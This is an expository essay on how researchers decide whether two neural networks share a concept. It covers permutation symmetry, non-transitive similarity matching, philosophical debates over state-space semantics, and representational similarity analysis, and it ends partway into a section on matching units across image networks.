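# When two neural networks share a concept: identifying a concept with a class of internal states

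## What it takes for two networks to share a concept

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into an output through many small arithmetic steps. During training, an algorithm adjusts the numbers used in those steps over many examples until the outputs are right often enough. Researchers who look inside a trained network sometimes find a quantity that rises whenever the input contains, say, a dog or a date, and they say the network has that concept. If they find a similar quantity in a second network, they say the two networks share the concept. Making these claims requires a rule for which internal states, in which networks, count as the same concept. Several obvious rules fail, some for reasons that better measurement would not fix.

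*Use and usability* (2026), a comparison of how philosophers, neuroscientists, cognitive scientists and computer scientists talk about representation, applies the term "internal state" to any measured state of a system, whether or not the state turns out to represent anything. The term is deliberately neutral, which is useful because two networks could have closely matching states that represent nothing in particular.

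### One network in two orders

A network small enough to work out by hand shows why we can't compare two networks' internal states directly. It has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, three units in the middle and one output. A unit is one artificial neuron. It multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and passes on the sum, or zero if the sum is negative. Unit 1 computes $x_1 + x_2$, unit 2 computes $x_1 - x_2$, and unit 3 copies $x_2$. The output is unit 1's value plus twice unit 2's, minus unit 3's. Units that work side by side form a layer, and the three in the middle form a hidden layer because their values are neither input nor output. Their values for a given input $(x_1, x_2)$ make up the layer's activation pattern, a vector with one coordinate for each unit.

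We can reorder the hidden layer so that unit 3 comes first, unit 1 second and unit 2 third, with each unit keeping its incoming and outgoing weights.

| Input $(x_1, x_2)$ | Pattern in the original | Pattern after the shuffle | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 1) | 3 |
| (0, 1) | (1, 0, 1) | (1, 1, 0) | 0 |
| (2, 1) | (3, 1, 1) | (1, 3, 1) | 4 |

The two networks compute the same output for every input, yet their patterns disagree in every row. The pattern (1, 1, 0) also occurs in both columns, but for different inputs. Comparing the networks coordinate by coordinate would therefore show a perfect match between a state that leads to the output 3 and a state that leads to the output 0.

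Crisostomi, Fumero and colleagues (2024), in *$C^2M^3$*, a paper on merging several networks into one, give the general argument. Write $W$ for the weights into the hidden layer, $V$ for the weights out of it, $\sigma$ for the rule that each unit applies to its sum, and $P$ for the matrix that reorders the units. Because $\sigma$ treats each coordinate separately, it makes no difference whether the reordering comes before it or after it, so the shuffled layer's pattern is $\sigma(PWx) = P\sigma(Wx)$. The outgoing weights, reordered to match, are $VP^{\top}$, and

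$$VP^{\top}P\,\sigma(Wx) = V\sigma(Wx),$$

since $P^{\top}P$ is the identity. Three units allow six orders; a hundred allow more than $10^{157}$. Which of them a network ends up with depends on accidents of training, among them the seed, the number that fixes random choices such as the starting weights.

Williams, Kornblith and colleagues (2021) point out in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* that the units of two networks have no direct correspondence, even when the networks have equally many. Researchers therefore run both networks on the same fixed collection of inputs, called a probe set. They record the results for each network in a matrix with a row for each input and a column for each unit, as Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) describe in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*. Each row stands for the same input in both matrices, so units can be matched by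 comparing their columns. In the example, unit 2 of the original network takes the values 1, 0, 1 over the probe set, and only the third unit of the shuffled network does the same, so someone who didn't know about the shuffle could undo it from the matrices. Networks from separate training runs are not exact shuffles of each other, and their columns at best resemble one another.

### Coffee with and without the cup

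Pairing off columns also assumes that single units are the right things to pair. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, called a scheme local if it gives each entity its own unit. In a distributed representation, a pattern over many units represents each entity, and each unit helps represent many entities. They acknowledged that the distinction is not sharp, because in some local schemes activity spreads from a concept's own unit to the units of similar concepts, so one concept activates many units there too. The main remaining difference is that a local scheme has one particular unit for each concept, which a designer can name.

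A distributed scheme can still represent a general concept as an exact pattern over some of its units. Hinton and colleagues imagined one group of units that has the same pattern for all apes, and a second group whose pattern differs between gorillas, gibbons and chimpanzees. The first group's pattern then represents the concept of an ape. A pattern over any other subset of the units can define another type, such as pets, and one animal can belong to several types at once.

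The coffee example in cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky's 1988 article on the proper treatment of connectionism (the study of the mind through networks of simple units) is less exact. Four years earlier, in a debate, Zenon Pylyshyn, a critic of connectionism, had suggested extracting the concept of coffee from a distributed pattern by subtracting the representation of a cup without coffee from that of a cup with coffee. Smolensky carried out the subtraction on a made-up set of features. A cup with coffee switches on units for brown liquid with a flat top, brown liquid with curved sides and bottom, brown liquid touching porcelain, hot liquid, an upright container with a handle, and a burnt odour. Subtracting the empty cup removes the container and leaves the other five features, which represent coffee as it occurs in a cup. One of them, brown liquid touching porcelain, is a feature of the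 coffee and the cup together.

The choice of a cup is arbitrary. One could instead subtract the pattern for a can without coffee from the pattern for a can with coffee, or do the same with a tree or a man, and each subtraction would leave a different remainder. The remainder for a tree, for example, would not include hot liquid in porcelain. The network therefore has a family of coffee patterns that overlap in various ways, related by what Smolensky calls a "family resemblance". The overlaps explain why the network processes the various coffees alike. On this account, approximate equivalence among the patterns plays nearly the same role as the exact equivalence of a repeated symbol in a conventional program, though the difference matters for much of what follows.

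### Which states, and which counterpart

Two questions are easy to confuse here. The first is which states of a single network count as a concept, such as coffee. The answer might be a unit, a direction in the space of activation patterns, a subspace, or a family like the one above. Researchers now often take their candidates from a sparse autoencoder, a small additional network that learns to rewrite each activation pattern as a sum of a few directions. Some researchers who compare vision models start from the inputs instead, and define a visual concept as an equivalence class of images. The second question is which states in another network correspond to the states that count as coffee in the first.

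Either question can be answered without answering the other. In the shuffled network, it is known exactly which unit corresponds to which, although nobody has identified the concept that any of the three units stands for. Identifying a concept carelessly in one network can also ruin a comparison between two. Suppose a researcher isolates coffee in a cup in one network and coffee in a can in the other, finds little similarity, and concludes that the networks do not share the concept of coffee. The mismatch may come entirely from the choice of containers. One network might also have a single direction for all coffee while the other has separate directions for the drink and the beans. No one-to-one pairing of directions can then be right.

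### Similar enough is not the same

Whatever the states are, a rule that sorts them into concepts has to be an equivalence relation. It must be reflexive (every state matches itself), symmetric (if $a$ matches $b$, then $b$ matches $a$), and transitive (if $a$ matches $b$ and $b$ matches $c$, then $a$ matches $c$). For example, "has the same birthday as" is an equivalence relation, and it divides people into at most 366 non-overlapping groups, called equivalence classes. Conversely, any division into non-overlapping groups defines an equivalence relation, so a rule that lacks one of the three properties does not divide the states into concepts.

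Exact rules can meet the standard. Klabunde and colleagues count two layers' activation matrices as equivalent if some transformation from a chosen set turns one into the other. The set must be a group, meaning that it contains the transformation that changes nothing, it contains the inverse of each member, and performing any two members in succession gives another member. These conditions make the relation reflexive, symmetric and transitive, respectively. The reorderings of a layer's units form a group, so "the same up to a reordering" is an equivalence relation, and the two little networks belong to the same class.

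But separately trained networks almost never match exactly, so researchers set a tolerance. A common measure of how closely two directions match is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposites. For example, in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) count a direction from one training run and its best match in another as the same feature if their cosine is at least 0.7.

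Matching vectors by whether their cosine reaches a threshold of 0.7 is reflexive and symmetric, but not transitive. For example, if three unit vectors lie in a plane at 0, 40 and 80 degrees, the first and second match with a cosine of 0.77, as do the second and third, but the first and third have a cosine of only 0.17 and do not match. A family resemblance inside a single network can also fail to be transitive. Suppose coffee in a cup activates units 1 to 4 equally, coffee in a can activates units 3 to 6, and coffee on a tree activates units 5 to 8. The cup and the can share half of their active units, as do the can and the tree, but the cup and the tree share none.

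A stricter threshold makes each step smaller, but enough small steps still add up to a large one. A better-behaved measure doesn't solve this problem either. Williams and colleagues argue for distances that obey the triangle inequality, which limits how far apart two things can be when both are close to a third, and they show that several popular similarity scores violate it. Angles obey it, but a cosine of 0.7 corresponds to about 45.6 degrees, so two directions that both match a third can be up to 91 degrees apart, and therefore unrelated. A chain of four matches, with 45 degrees between each direction and the next, can lead from a direction to its exact opposite.

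A similarity threshold may still be transitive on a particular collection of features. If the vectors form tight clusters with wide gaps between them, a threshold set within the gap sorts them correctly, but whether they form such clusters has to be measured. Lim and colleagues found some encouraging evidence of such a gap. In their main dictionaries, a feature's activity across pieces of text had a median correlation of 0.90 with that of its best match in another run, and 0.03 or less with that of its second-best match. These correlations compare only pairs of features, so they don't establish transitivity, which is a property of triples.

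### Joining the chains or cutting them

Philosophers faced the same problem with criteria of identity for colours, species and persons. In *Closer*, De Clercq and Horsten (2005) build on work by Timothy Williamson to ask how to replace a relation that is reflexive and symmetric, but not transitive, with an equivalence relation as close to it as possible.

When matching isn't transitive, one way to form classes is to group everything connected by a chain of matches. This always gives a unique result, but the result can be useless. For example, neighbouring shades look the same, so this method would put orange and yellow in one class, and eventually all colours. Statisticians call this procedure single-linkage clustering. It tends to produce long, thin clusters whose ends are farther apart than members of two different clusters are. In a large collection of features, a few intermediate ones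 could merge groups that have nothing else in common.

The opposite repair cuts chains by removing some of the matches. With the three vectors, we can either keep the first and second together and leave the third alone, or keep the second and third together and leave the first alone. The relation gives no reason to prefer one cut over the other. De Clercq and Horsten therefore also allow mixtures, which add some matches and remove others, and they score each candidate by the number of pairs it changes. In their five-object illustration, joining changes four pairs, cutting changes three and a mixture changes only two. For the three vectors, joining and the two cuts tie, because joining adds one pair and each cut removes one.

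So we need a further criterion to choose a grouping. Preferring the fewest classes would select the merged one, even though two of its members are nearly perpendicular. De Clercq and Horsten suggest weighting each pair by one's confidence that it belongs together. With the cosine as the weight, merging has a penalty of 1.29 and each cut has a penalty of 1.17, which rules out the merger and leaves the two cuts tied. Moving the middle vector by a single degree would break the tie, so a slightly different training run could put it in the other concept.

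### When the order of comparison matters

Researchers who match features compare networks in pairs and rarely construct equivalence classes explicitly. If the matching relation is ill-defined, their results depend on which network they start from.

Lim and colleagues choose one run as the anchor, and the number of features they count as stable can depend on which run they choose. They call a feature in the anchor run stable if it has a match in every other run and unstable if it has a match in none. Any other feature gets no label. If three runs yield one feature each, at 0, 40 and 80 degrees, and features match when they are 40 degrees apart but not 80, then the middle run's feature matches both of the others. Using that run as the anchor gives one stable feature. Using either of the other runs gives none, because its feature has only one match and so gets no label.

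A best-match rule can also give different counts of shared features for the same two networks, depending on which network it starts from. If one network has directions at 0 and 30 degrees and the other has a single direction at 20 degrees, both of the first network's features match the same feature in the second. The count is then two starting from the first network and one starting from the second. A one-to-one assignment would give one pair and leave one feature unmatched. The practical effect varies, but *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that best-match and one-to-one matching picked out almost identical sets of matched features, with an overlap of 0.978 on a scale from 0 to 1.

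One-to-one assignments can become inconsistent when a third network is added. Crisostomi and colleagues took Git Re-Basin, an earlier method that reorders the units of one network to fit another, and followed its matchings from network A to B, on to C and back to A. The units did not return to their original places, and the weights ended at a distance of about 41 from where they had started, whichever of the three networks came first. Even with two networks, the matching from A to B need not be the reverse of the matching from B to A. *Model Merging* (2026) also describes this dependence on an arbitrary choice of direction. Crisostomi and colleagues avoid the inconsistency by matching every network to one common ordering, which they call the universe, and mapping A to B only through it. Units matched to the same place in the universe then form equivalence classes. But the method assigns every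 unit a place, however little it resembles the other units there, so this consistency is not evidence that the members of a class share a concept.

Researchers can pass names along the same chains of matches. Suppose a researcher inspects the feature at 0 degrees, decides that it responds to coffee, and gives the same name to each feature that matches one already named. The feature at 80 degrees then gets the name because it matches the feature at 40 degrees, even though it doesn't match the one at 0 degrees directly. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) tests matched features of an image model by their effect on the model's output, but leaves open whether a feature that passes the test keeps its name in the other run. Answering that would require images with much denser labels for object parts and textures.

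## Small networks and the philosophers' dispute over sameness of content

Philosophers encountered the problem of shared concepts in very small networks. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, trained a network of 21 units to judge sixteen sentences about animals true or false, then trained a second network on those sentences plus one more. Both networks judged "Dogs have fur" true, but the philosophers argued that the two shared no internal feature that counted as storing this fact.

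### Storing the fact that dogs have fur

The original network, Network A, has sixteen input units, four hidden units and one output unit. Eight inputs code the animal and eight code the attribute, so "Dogs have fur" becomes 11000011 followed by 00001111. The training set had ten true sentences and six false ones, such as "Fish have fleas". Ramsey and colleagues adjusted the weights by backpropagation, the standard training algorithm, until the output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one. Network A also generalized to new sentences, accepting "Cats have legs" and rejecting "Cats have scales". Network B was trained the same way, with "Fish have eggs" added as a seventeenth sentence.

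Older models of memory, called semantic networks, give each fact its own node in a diagram, so a modeller can delete one fact without affecting the rest. People assume something similar when they talk about beliefs. Henry can wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. Inspector Clouseau may have two grounds for thinking that the butler is lying, one about a closed hotel and one about a cancelled train, and it makes sense to ask which led him to the conclusion. Ramsey and colleagues use the term propositional modularity for this assumption that beliefs are separate, meaningful states, each of which can play a part on one occasion and none on another. Nothing in Network A fits that description. Each weight affects the answers to many sentences, so Ramsey and colleagues see no sense in asking whether the network's information about dogs' fur played a part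 in its answer about cats.

The comparison with Network B extends the argument to whole collections of networks. A and B differ in many of their weights, and none of these differences corresponds to the added fact about fish. Networks trained on a few more or fewer sentences would differ again. All of them store the fact that dogs have fur, but Ramsey and colleagues find no projectable feature that they share. A projectable feature is one that supports predictions about new cases, as being copper supports predictions about conducting electricity. Described in terms of units and weights, these networks form only a "chaotically disjunctive set".

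They conclude that if human memory works like these networks, then beliefs do not exist, just as phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought burning things released, does not exist. In reply to such arguments, *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* points out that quantum physics doesn't vindicate our belief in tables and chairs either, and nobody infers that they don't exist.

For comparing networks, the argument's weaker step is the earlier one, in which Ramsey, Stich and Garon looked for common features in the weights. Weights can look different when nothing of interest differs, as in the shuffled network. Retraining Network A on its own sixteen sentences from other starting weights might have changed its weights as much as adding the extra sentence did. So the widespread differences between A and B are compatible with a common structure that would show up in some other description.

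Critics suggested that a network's belief might be its activation pattern. For "Dogs have fur", this would be the values 21, 75, 73 and 12 in the hidden units of Network A. Ramsey and colleagues answer that people hold many beliefs at once and keep them for years, whereas a network has only one pattern at a time and has this one only while the sentence is at its input. The critics then proposed that the belief is the network's lasting disposition to produce the pattern. Ramsey and colleagues answer that the same weights underlie all such dispositions, so one can't be active while the others are idle, in the way that one of Clouseau's beliefs can. Both answers concern what it takes to be a belief, and they leave open whether the pattern for "Dogs have fur" in Network A has a counterpart in Network B.

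### Concepts as places

The philosopher Paul Churchland was sceptical of beliefs and desires, but he proposed an account of what activation patterns mean. A pattern over $n$ units is a point in an $n$-dimensional space. In Churchland's state-space semantics, a concept is a position or region in such a space, and the closer two concepts are, the more similar their meanings. One of his illustrations places faces in a three-dimensional space, where each dimension stands for a property of faces, though he thought a realistic space would need at least twenty dimensions.

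Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, list several findings that the view explains. People largely agree about which things are similar, they recognise a word faster just after a related one, and they treat some members of a category as more typical than others.

State-space semantics replaces sameness of meaning with closeness of meaning, which suits the inexact matches between separately trained networks. Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore attacked it in a 1992 book and again in *All at Sea in Semantic Space* (1999). In the 1999 paper, they argue that theories of meaning need sameness for purposes that closeness cannot serve, and that Churchland had in any case failed to define closeness between two different minds.

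### What closeness cannot do

Theories of meaning should say when a sentence is true. For example, "Nixon is dead" is true if and only if Nixon is dead. A theory based on similarity would presumably link "is dead" to a range of properties similar to being dead, such as being comatose on one's deathbed. But "Nixon is dead" is false if Nixon is merely comatose. Fodor and Lepore add that settling for rough truth does not help, because dogs are similar to cats, yet it isn't even roughly true that dogs are cats.

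Such theories should also explain composition, or how the meanings of words determine the meaning of a sentence. "Brown" has to contribute the same thing to "brown dog" as to "brown cat". According to Fodor and Lepore, wholes made of similar parts need not be similar themselves. A cat is similar to a leopard, since both are felines, and a leopard is similar to an explosion, since both are dangerous, but a cat is not similar to an explosion. Similarity is therefore not transitive for meanings, just as it wasn't for the three vectors.

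As an argument about composition, though, the example is incomplete, because the sentence about the leopard is not part of the sentence about the explosion. If "cat" contributes exactly its own meaning to a sentence, then anything similar to that meaning is similar to part of the sentence's meaning, which is not a problem. A problem arises if the word's contribution is only similar to its meaning elsewhere. Each new phrase can then add another small difference, and the final meaning can be very different from the original.

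Translation has the same problem. A finite set of translation rules has to cover infinitely many sentences, so it must pair individual words and build sentences from those pairs. If the paired words are only similar in meaning, the resulting sentences may not be similar.

The last use of sameness of content is to explain what people do. Someone who wants a diamond has a reason to go to a certain shop if they believe it sells diamonds, but not if they believe it sells imitation diamonds, however good the imitations are. The belief and the desire explain why the person goes there only if they are about the same thing.

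These cases reflect the fact that identical things are alike in every respect, while similar things may be alike in only some, and it can matter a great deal which. Fodor and Lepore illustrate this with two landscapes that are nearly identical, except that one has a tiger in it.

A researcher who says that two networks share a concept may not need everything a theory of meaning provides. Knowing roughly where the second network places pictures in its space of internal states may be enough to predict which ones it will confuse. But two states can be close on every input anyone has tried and still differ on an untried input in a way that changes the output.

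### Spaces with different axes

Fodor and Lepore object that Churchland had no definition of closeness, which depends on what the axes stand for. In a space of faces where one axis is the width of the nose, neighbouring points may stand for faces that look alike. If we replace that axis with the weight of the face's owner, they no longer do. So we can't define closeness without saying which properties the axes stand for. Fodor and Lepore also ask what gives an axis its meaning. If causal contact with red things makes one axis stand for redness, then causal contact with dogs could make some internal state stand for dogs, and we would no longer need its position in the space to explain its meaning.

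Two people's concepts may lie in spaces with different axes. If Ann thinks that Nebraska is about a thousand miles from Guadalajara, and Ben has never heard of Guadalajara, Ann's space has an axis, nearness to Guadalajara, that Ben's lacks. Fodor and Lepore say that similarity is undefined between concepts in spaces of different dimensions, so we cannot use the theory to measure how similar Ann's and Ben's concepts of Nebraska are. The same problem arises literally in neural networks, because the distance between a pattern over three units and a pattern over ten is undefined.

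Laakso and Cottrell, a philosopher and a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, accepted that a state's meaning depends on its relations to other states in the same space, but denied that comparing two spaces requires matching their axes. They proposed that points in two spaces represent the same thing if each has the same distance relations to the other points in its own space. These distances can be compared even when the spaces have different numbers of dimensions.

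Two invented networks that sort colours show how the method works. Network X has two hidden units and Network Y has three. We give both networks the same samples of red, purple and green, record the hidden layer's pattern for each sample, and compute the straight-line distance between every pair of patterns within each network.

| | Network X | Network Y |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern for red | (0.1, 0.1) | (0.3, 0.2, 0.4) |
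| Pattern for purple | (0.4, 0.1) | (0.2, 0.4, 0.2) |
| Pattern for green | (0.1, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.6, 0.8) |
| Distance from red to purple | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Distance from red to green | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Distance from purple to green | 0.5 | 0.7 |

The final step is to correlate the two lists of distances. If $d_k$ are the distances in X, $e_k$ the distances in Y, and $\bar d$ and $\bar e$ their averages, the correlation is

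$$r = \frac{\sum_k (d_k-\bar d)(e_k-\bar e)}{\sqrt{\sum_k (d_k-\bar d)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_k (e_k-\bar e)^2}}.$$

Here the averages are 0.4 and about 0.53, and $r$ is 0.96. Both networks put red closest to purple and purple farthest from green. If Network Y's patterns for purple and green were swapped, $r$ would fall to 0.24. With $m$ inputs, each list has $m(m-1)/2$ distances.

Rotating, reflecting or shifting all the points in one space doesn't change the distances between them, so the correlation stays the same. Stretching the space evenly multiplies every distance by the same factor, which doesn't change the correlation either. Reordering the units also has no effect, so the two shuffled networks from the previous section would score exactly 1.

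However, two arrangements can score 1 without having the same shape, because adding a constant to every distance also leaves the correlation unchanged. For example, the sides of a triangle measuring 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 correlate perfectly with those of a triangle measuring 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, but only the first triangle has a right angle.

For a fixed set of inputs, perfect correlation is an equivalence relation, so it sorts layers into classes. Correlation above a lower threshold is not transitive, because a correlation is the cosine between the two lists after subtracting each one's average. The relation also sorts whole layers, and it pairs Network X's pattern for red with Network Y's only because the same sample produced both.

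### Colour networks with different senses

Laakso and Cottrell tried the method on networks that sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. The raw data were measurements of light at 61 wavelengths, and the first experiment used twelve of them. They presented the samples in four encodings, which they compared to the sensory systems of different species.

| Encoding | What the network receives for each sample | Input units |
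|---|---|---|
| Real | Twelve light intensities, scaled to lie between 0 and 1 | 12 |
| Binary | The same intensities as eight-digit binary numbers | 96 |
| Gaussian | Each intensity as a bump of activity over five units | 60 |
| Sequential | The sample's three-digit position in a list sorted by colour | 3 |

They trained five networks on each encoding, each with three hidden units and different starting weights. Networks with the same encoding had correlations above 0.87. Networks with different encodings also agreed well, with correlations above 0.8 among the real, binary and Gaussian groups and somewhat lower correlations between these groups and the sequential group. But the real and Gaussian encodings were nearly perfectly correlated before any training, and the binary encoding had a correlation of about 0.6 with each of them. Only the sequential networks had a really different sense,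 since their input contained no information about the light except what could be inferred from how the list was sorted.

In the second experiment, Laakso and Cottrell varied the number of hidden units from one to ten and used only the real encoding, now with all 61 measurements, and a version of the sequential encoding. Networks with one or two hidden units failed to learn the task. Among the rest, the average correlation between networks of different sizes was 0.934 for each encoding. The networks had not simply copied their inputs, because the distances between hidden patterns correlated only weakly with the distances between input patterns (0.232 for the real encoding and 0.333 for the sequential one). The correlation between networks trained on different encodings was only about 0.3, which Laakso and Cottrell thought was most likely due to the shorter training in this experiment.

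A layer of three units and a layer of ten can have nearly the same pattern of distances, so the results for size answer the objection about dimensions fairly directly. The results for different senses are much less convincing. All the networks that learned the task learned the same five labels, but this did not by itself give them similar structures, since the correlation was about 0.3 where the inputs differed most.

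The high correlations also need careful interpretation. A network that sorts colours successfully will tend to put samples with the same label close together and samples with different labels far apart, so the distances in any two successful networks will be correlated to some extent. A correlation over all pairs of samples mixes this effect with finer similarities, such as whether both networks place purple nearer to red than to green. Correlating only the distances between the average patterns of the five colours would have helped to separate the two.

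### Do matching neurons have matching meanings?

Churchland called the method a decisive answer to Fodor and Lepore, who replied to the result before a longer version appeared in a journal in 2000. They distinguish semantic spaces, whose axes stand for properties such as hardness, from neural spaces, in which each axis is the activity of one neuron. Laakso and Cottrell compared neural spaces, so they showed at most that systems with different numbers of neurons can be in similar neural states. Showing that these states have similar meanings requires a further argument that the mapping between neural spaces preserves meaning, and Fodor and Lepore find no such argument in Churchland.

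They also offer a counterexample in which Ann's space has axes for hardness, colour and weight, and Ben's has these and others. Both place rocks at the same point on the three shared axes, but Ben also has an axis for animacy and thinks rocks are more animate than turtles. Ann's space fits inside Ben's, yet we would hardly say they have similar concepts of a rock.

We can test the example with numbers. Suppose that on the three common axes the distance is 0.3 from rock to hammer, 0.4 from rock to turtle and 0.5 from hammer to turtle. Ben puts hammers at 0 for animacy, turtles at 0.5 and rocks at 0.8. In Ben's full space, the three distances are about 0.85, 0.50 and 0.71, and their correlation with Ann's is −0.41, so Laakso and Cottrell's method detects Ben's odd belief. The counterexample refutes the rule that two concepts match whenever one set of axes contains the other. Fodor and Lepore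 take this rule from a passage in which Churchland discusses spaces that contain arrangements of points with the same shape. An arrangement in which rocks are far from hammers does not have the same shape as one in which they are close.

Their argument about function is harder to answer. Suppose that in a small brain, a certain pattern of activity causes the animal to flee. If we put the same neurons into a larger brain and keep their connections to one another, the same pattern may cause something else or nothing at all, depending on how the new neurons respond to it. The distance method cannot detect this difference. In the example with three colours, the calculation did not use the weights from the hidden layer to the output.

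### Clusters as carriers of content

Shea's doctoral thesis, *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content* (2003), supplies an argument of the kind that Fodor and Lepore found missing. It starts from the observation that trained networks often classify new inputs correctly, which needs explaining because their weights were adjusted on other inputs. After training, the hidden layer's activation patterns often form clusters, and new inputs often produce patterns that fall into the same clusters. If this happens because the new inputs share a task-relevant property with the old ones, Shea thinks we should say that the cluster represents that property.

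To find what a cluster represents, we take all the inputs whose patterns fall in it and look for a property that they share and that distinguishes them from the inputs in other clusters. The property must bear on the classification the network has to make. NETtalk, a network from 1987 that learned to pronounce English text, separated vowels from consonants in its hidden layer, although its task was only to produce the individual sounds. This account also allows for error, which it needs to do because a state that can't misrepresent anything hardly counts as a representation. If the pattern for a new input falls in the vowel cluster but the input is a consonant, the network has misrepresented it.

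Earlier attempts to interpret hidden layers usually assigned a meaning to each unit and treated a pattern as a blend of those meanings. Shea objects that these meanings are complicated, change whenever someone adds or removes a unit, and are rarely the same in two networks. Clusters avoid these problems, and networks of different sizes can have clusters for the same property. In *Content and its vehicles in connectionist systems*, Shea (2007) again argues for stating explicitly which internal items carry content.

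If each cluster stands for exactly one property, then "stands for the same property as" is an equivalence relation. The comparison needs no similarity threshold, and no chain of near matches can link clusters that stand for different properties. Approximation still enters earlier, when someone draws the boundaries of the clusters, which Shea admits may be vague, and decides which property each cluster stands for. A well-known story about a network trained to spot camouflaged tanks shows how hard the second decision can be. All the original photographs with tanks were taken in the morning and all those without tanks in the afternoon, so "contains a tank" and "taken in the morning" picked out the same pictures. The network did well on those photographs but failed on new ones because it had responded to the light.

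Clusters would not be the separate beliefs Ramsey and colleagues were looking for. A cluster groups several inputs, so Networks A and B might both have one for true sentences or for sentences about dogs, but probably not one for the single sentence "Dogs have fur". Still, a cluster common to both networks would be an internal feature that supports predictions about new sentences. Ramsey and colleagues argued that no such common feature could be found in the language of units and weights.

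Whether different networks arrive at the same arrangement seems to depend on the subject matter. Townsend's master's thesis, *Representation in Neural Networks* (2023), extended Laakso and Cottrell's method, which they had tested only on colours, to a much wider range of networks. Networks that sorted colours developed consistent arrangements, which also matched human judgements of colour. In networks that sorted faces, the relations between categories varied from one network to another and did not always match any intuitive similarity between faces. One likely reason is that the measurements of light already contain an order of colours, whereas a network can learn to tell three people apart without learning which two look most alike.

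### The same calculation in neuroscience

Neuroscientists who compare brains with computer models also have to match units of the model with measurements from the brain, such as the activity of a single cell or of a small volume of tissue in a scanner. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational Similarity Analysis*, introduced a method that makes this matching unnecessary. The researcher shows both systems the same stimuli and, for each system, computes a table of distances between its responses to different stimuli. The score is the correlation between the two tables. This is Laakso and Cottrell's procedure, with some freedom in the choice of distance and correlation. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* explains that the tables can be compared between animals, or between an animal and a model, because they leave out the roles of individual neurons.

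The method and its rivals are now very common. *Mind over metrics*, a researcher's essay in The Transmitter, describes the literature as "hopelessly replete" with competing measures and says that the field still lacks an agreed account of what it means for two neural systems to be alike. Brown and Farivar argue in *The topology of representational geometry* that comparing pairs of distances cannot capture the shape of a space, a more general objection than the one about the two triangles.

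Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, tested whether a high score shows that two systems respond to the same properties of their inputs. They began with objects described by two numbers, which can be drawn as points on a plane. One system's distances depended on how far apart two points were, and the other's depended on the angle between them as seen from the origin. The points (1, 0) and (3, 0), for example, are two units apart, but the angle between them is zero. For a set of birds and bicycles, the two systems still produced highly correlated tables of distances, because the points that were far apart also lay in different directions. The same two systems produced a low correlation for dogs and aeroplanes, which occupied other parts of the plane.

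Dujmović and colleagues next experimented with real image classifiers. They trained one network on ordinary photographs in ten categories. For a second network, they added a single coloured pixel to every training image, at a position that depended on the category. This network learned to rely on the pixel. It classified images perfectly when the pixel was there and performed near chance when it was not. The pixel had no effect on the first network.

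The experimenters chose the ten pixel positions so that if the ordinary network put two categories close together, their pixels were also close together on the image. On test images with pixels, the two networks' tables correlated about as highly as those of two ordinarily trained networks. The correlations were much lower in two control conditions. In one, the positions were unrelated to the ordinary network's distances, and in the other they ran opposite to them.

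Dujmović and colleagues also used this method with recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of macaques, a region that helps them recognise objects. They arranged small patches on the images to mirror the distances between the monkeys' neural responses. A network that relied entirely on the patches matched the recordings as well as a network trained on natural photographs did.

This result strongly supports Fodor and Lepore's claim that neural spaces can match without meanings matching. Distances in the two networks matched, although one network responded to the contents of the photograph and the other to a single pixel. The result is weaker evidence that distances could never show whether meanings match, because the same two networks had a low similarity score on images without the pixel. A wider choice of test images would have exposed the difference, but a researcher who doesn't know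 about the pixel has no particular reason to include images without it.

Shea's account doesn't clearly settle the case of the pixel network either. The network classifies new images correctly if they contain the pixel but not otherwise, so whether it generalises depends on which new images we test.

An experimenter planted these pixels, but Dujmović and colleagues argue that misleadingly high scores are also plausible for the image sets that researchers commonly use, because natural categories are nested. Dogs and cats are closer to each other than to ships in shape, colour and texture. A network that uses only shape and a network that uses only texture may therefore produce similar tables.

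Mamak and Miłkowski (2025), in *Meaning from matching*, defend structural similarity as a source of meaning, but hold that this kind of analysis cannot fully describe a representing system on its own. They argue that the system itself must use the similarity, for example by checking one source of information against another and detecting conflicts. The basic relation in their theory is a pair of maps between two systems of classification. One maps the categories of the first system to those of the second, and the other maps the things classified in the second system back to those in the first. The pair is exact if a thing falls under a category in one system just when its counterpart falls under the corresponding category in the other. Real systems only approximate this, so Mamak and Miłkowski also allow the condition to hold for only some things and categories. Exact pairs can be chained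 to give another exact pair, though a pair in one direction does not guarantee one in the other. Chaining does not work reliably for partial pairs, because the cases that one pair preserves may be the ones that the next loses.

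## Matching units across image networks trained from different seeds

Laakso and Cottrell compared distances to avoid having to match the units of one network to those of another. But two networks with the same design have the same number of units, and training might produce much the same units each time, in a different order. Li, Yosinski and colleagues looked for such a match between units in large image classifiers in *Convergent Learning* (2015), and later work on matching units largely builds on theirs.

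Four networks modelled on AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012, were trained on ImageNet photographs. They differed only in their random starting weights. Their validation accuracies were 58.65, 58.73, 58.79 and 58.84%, too close to suggest that the networks worked differently inside.

### A correlation for every pair of units

The first five layers of these networks are convolutional. A unit in such a layer, also called a channel, applies one small filter at every position in a picture, producing a grid of values. Li and colleagues recorded every unit's values at all positions in all the validation pictures. The between-network correlation of two units is the correlation between their lists of values, calculated with the formula used for Laakso and Cottrell's distances. It ignores differences in how strongly units respond, which can be large. In the second layer, a unit that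 responded to horizontal lines averaged 121.8 in one network, while similar units in two others averaged about 27.

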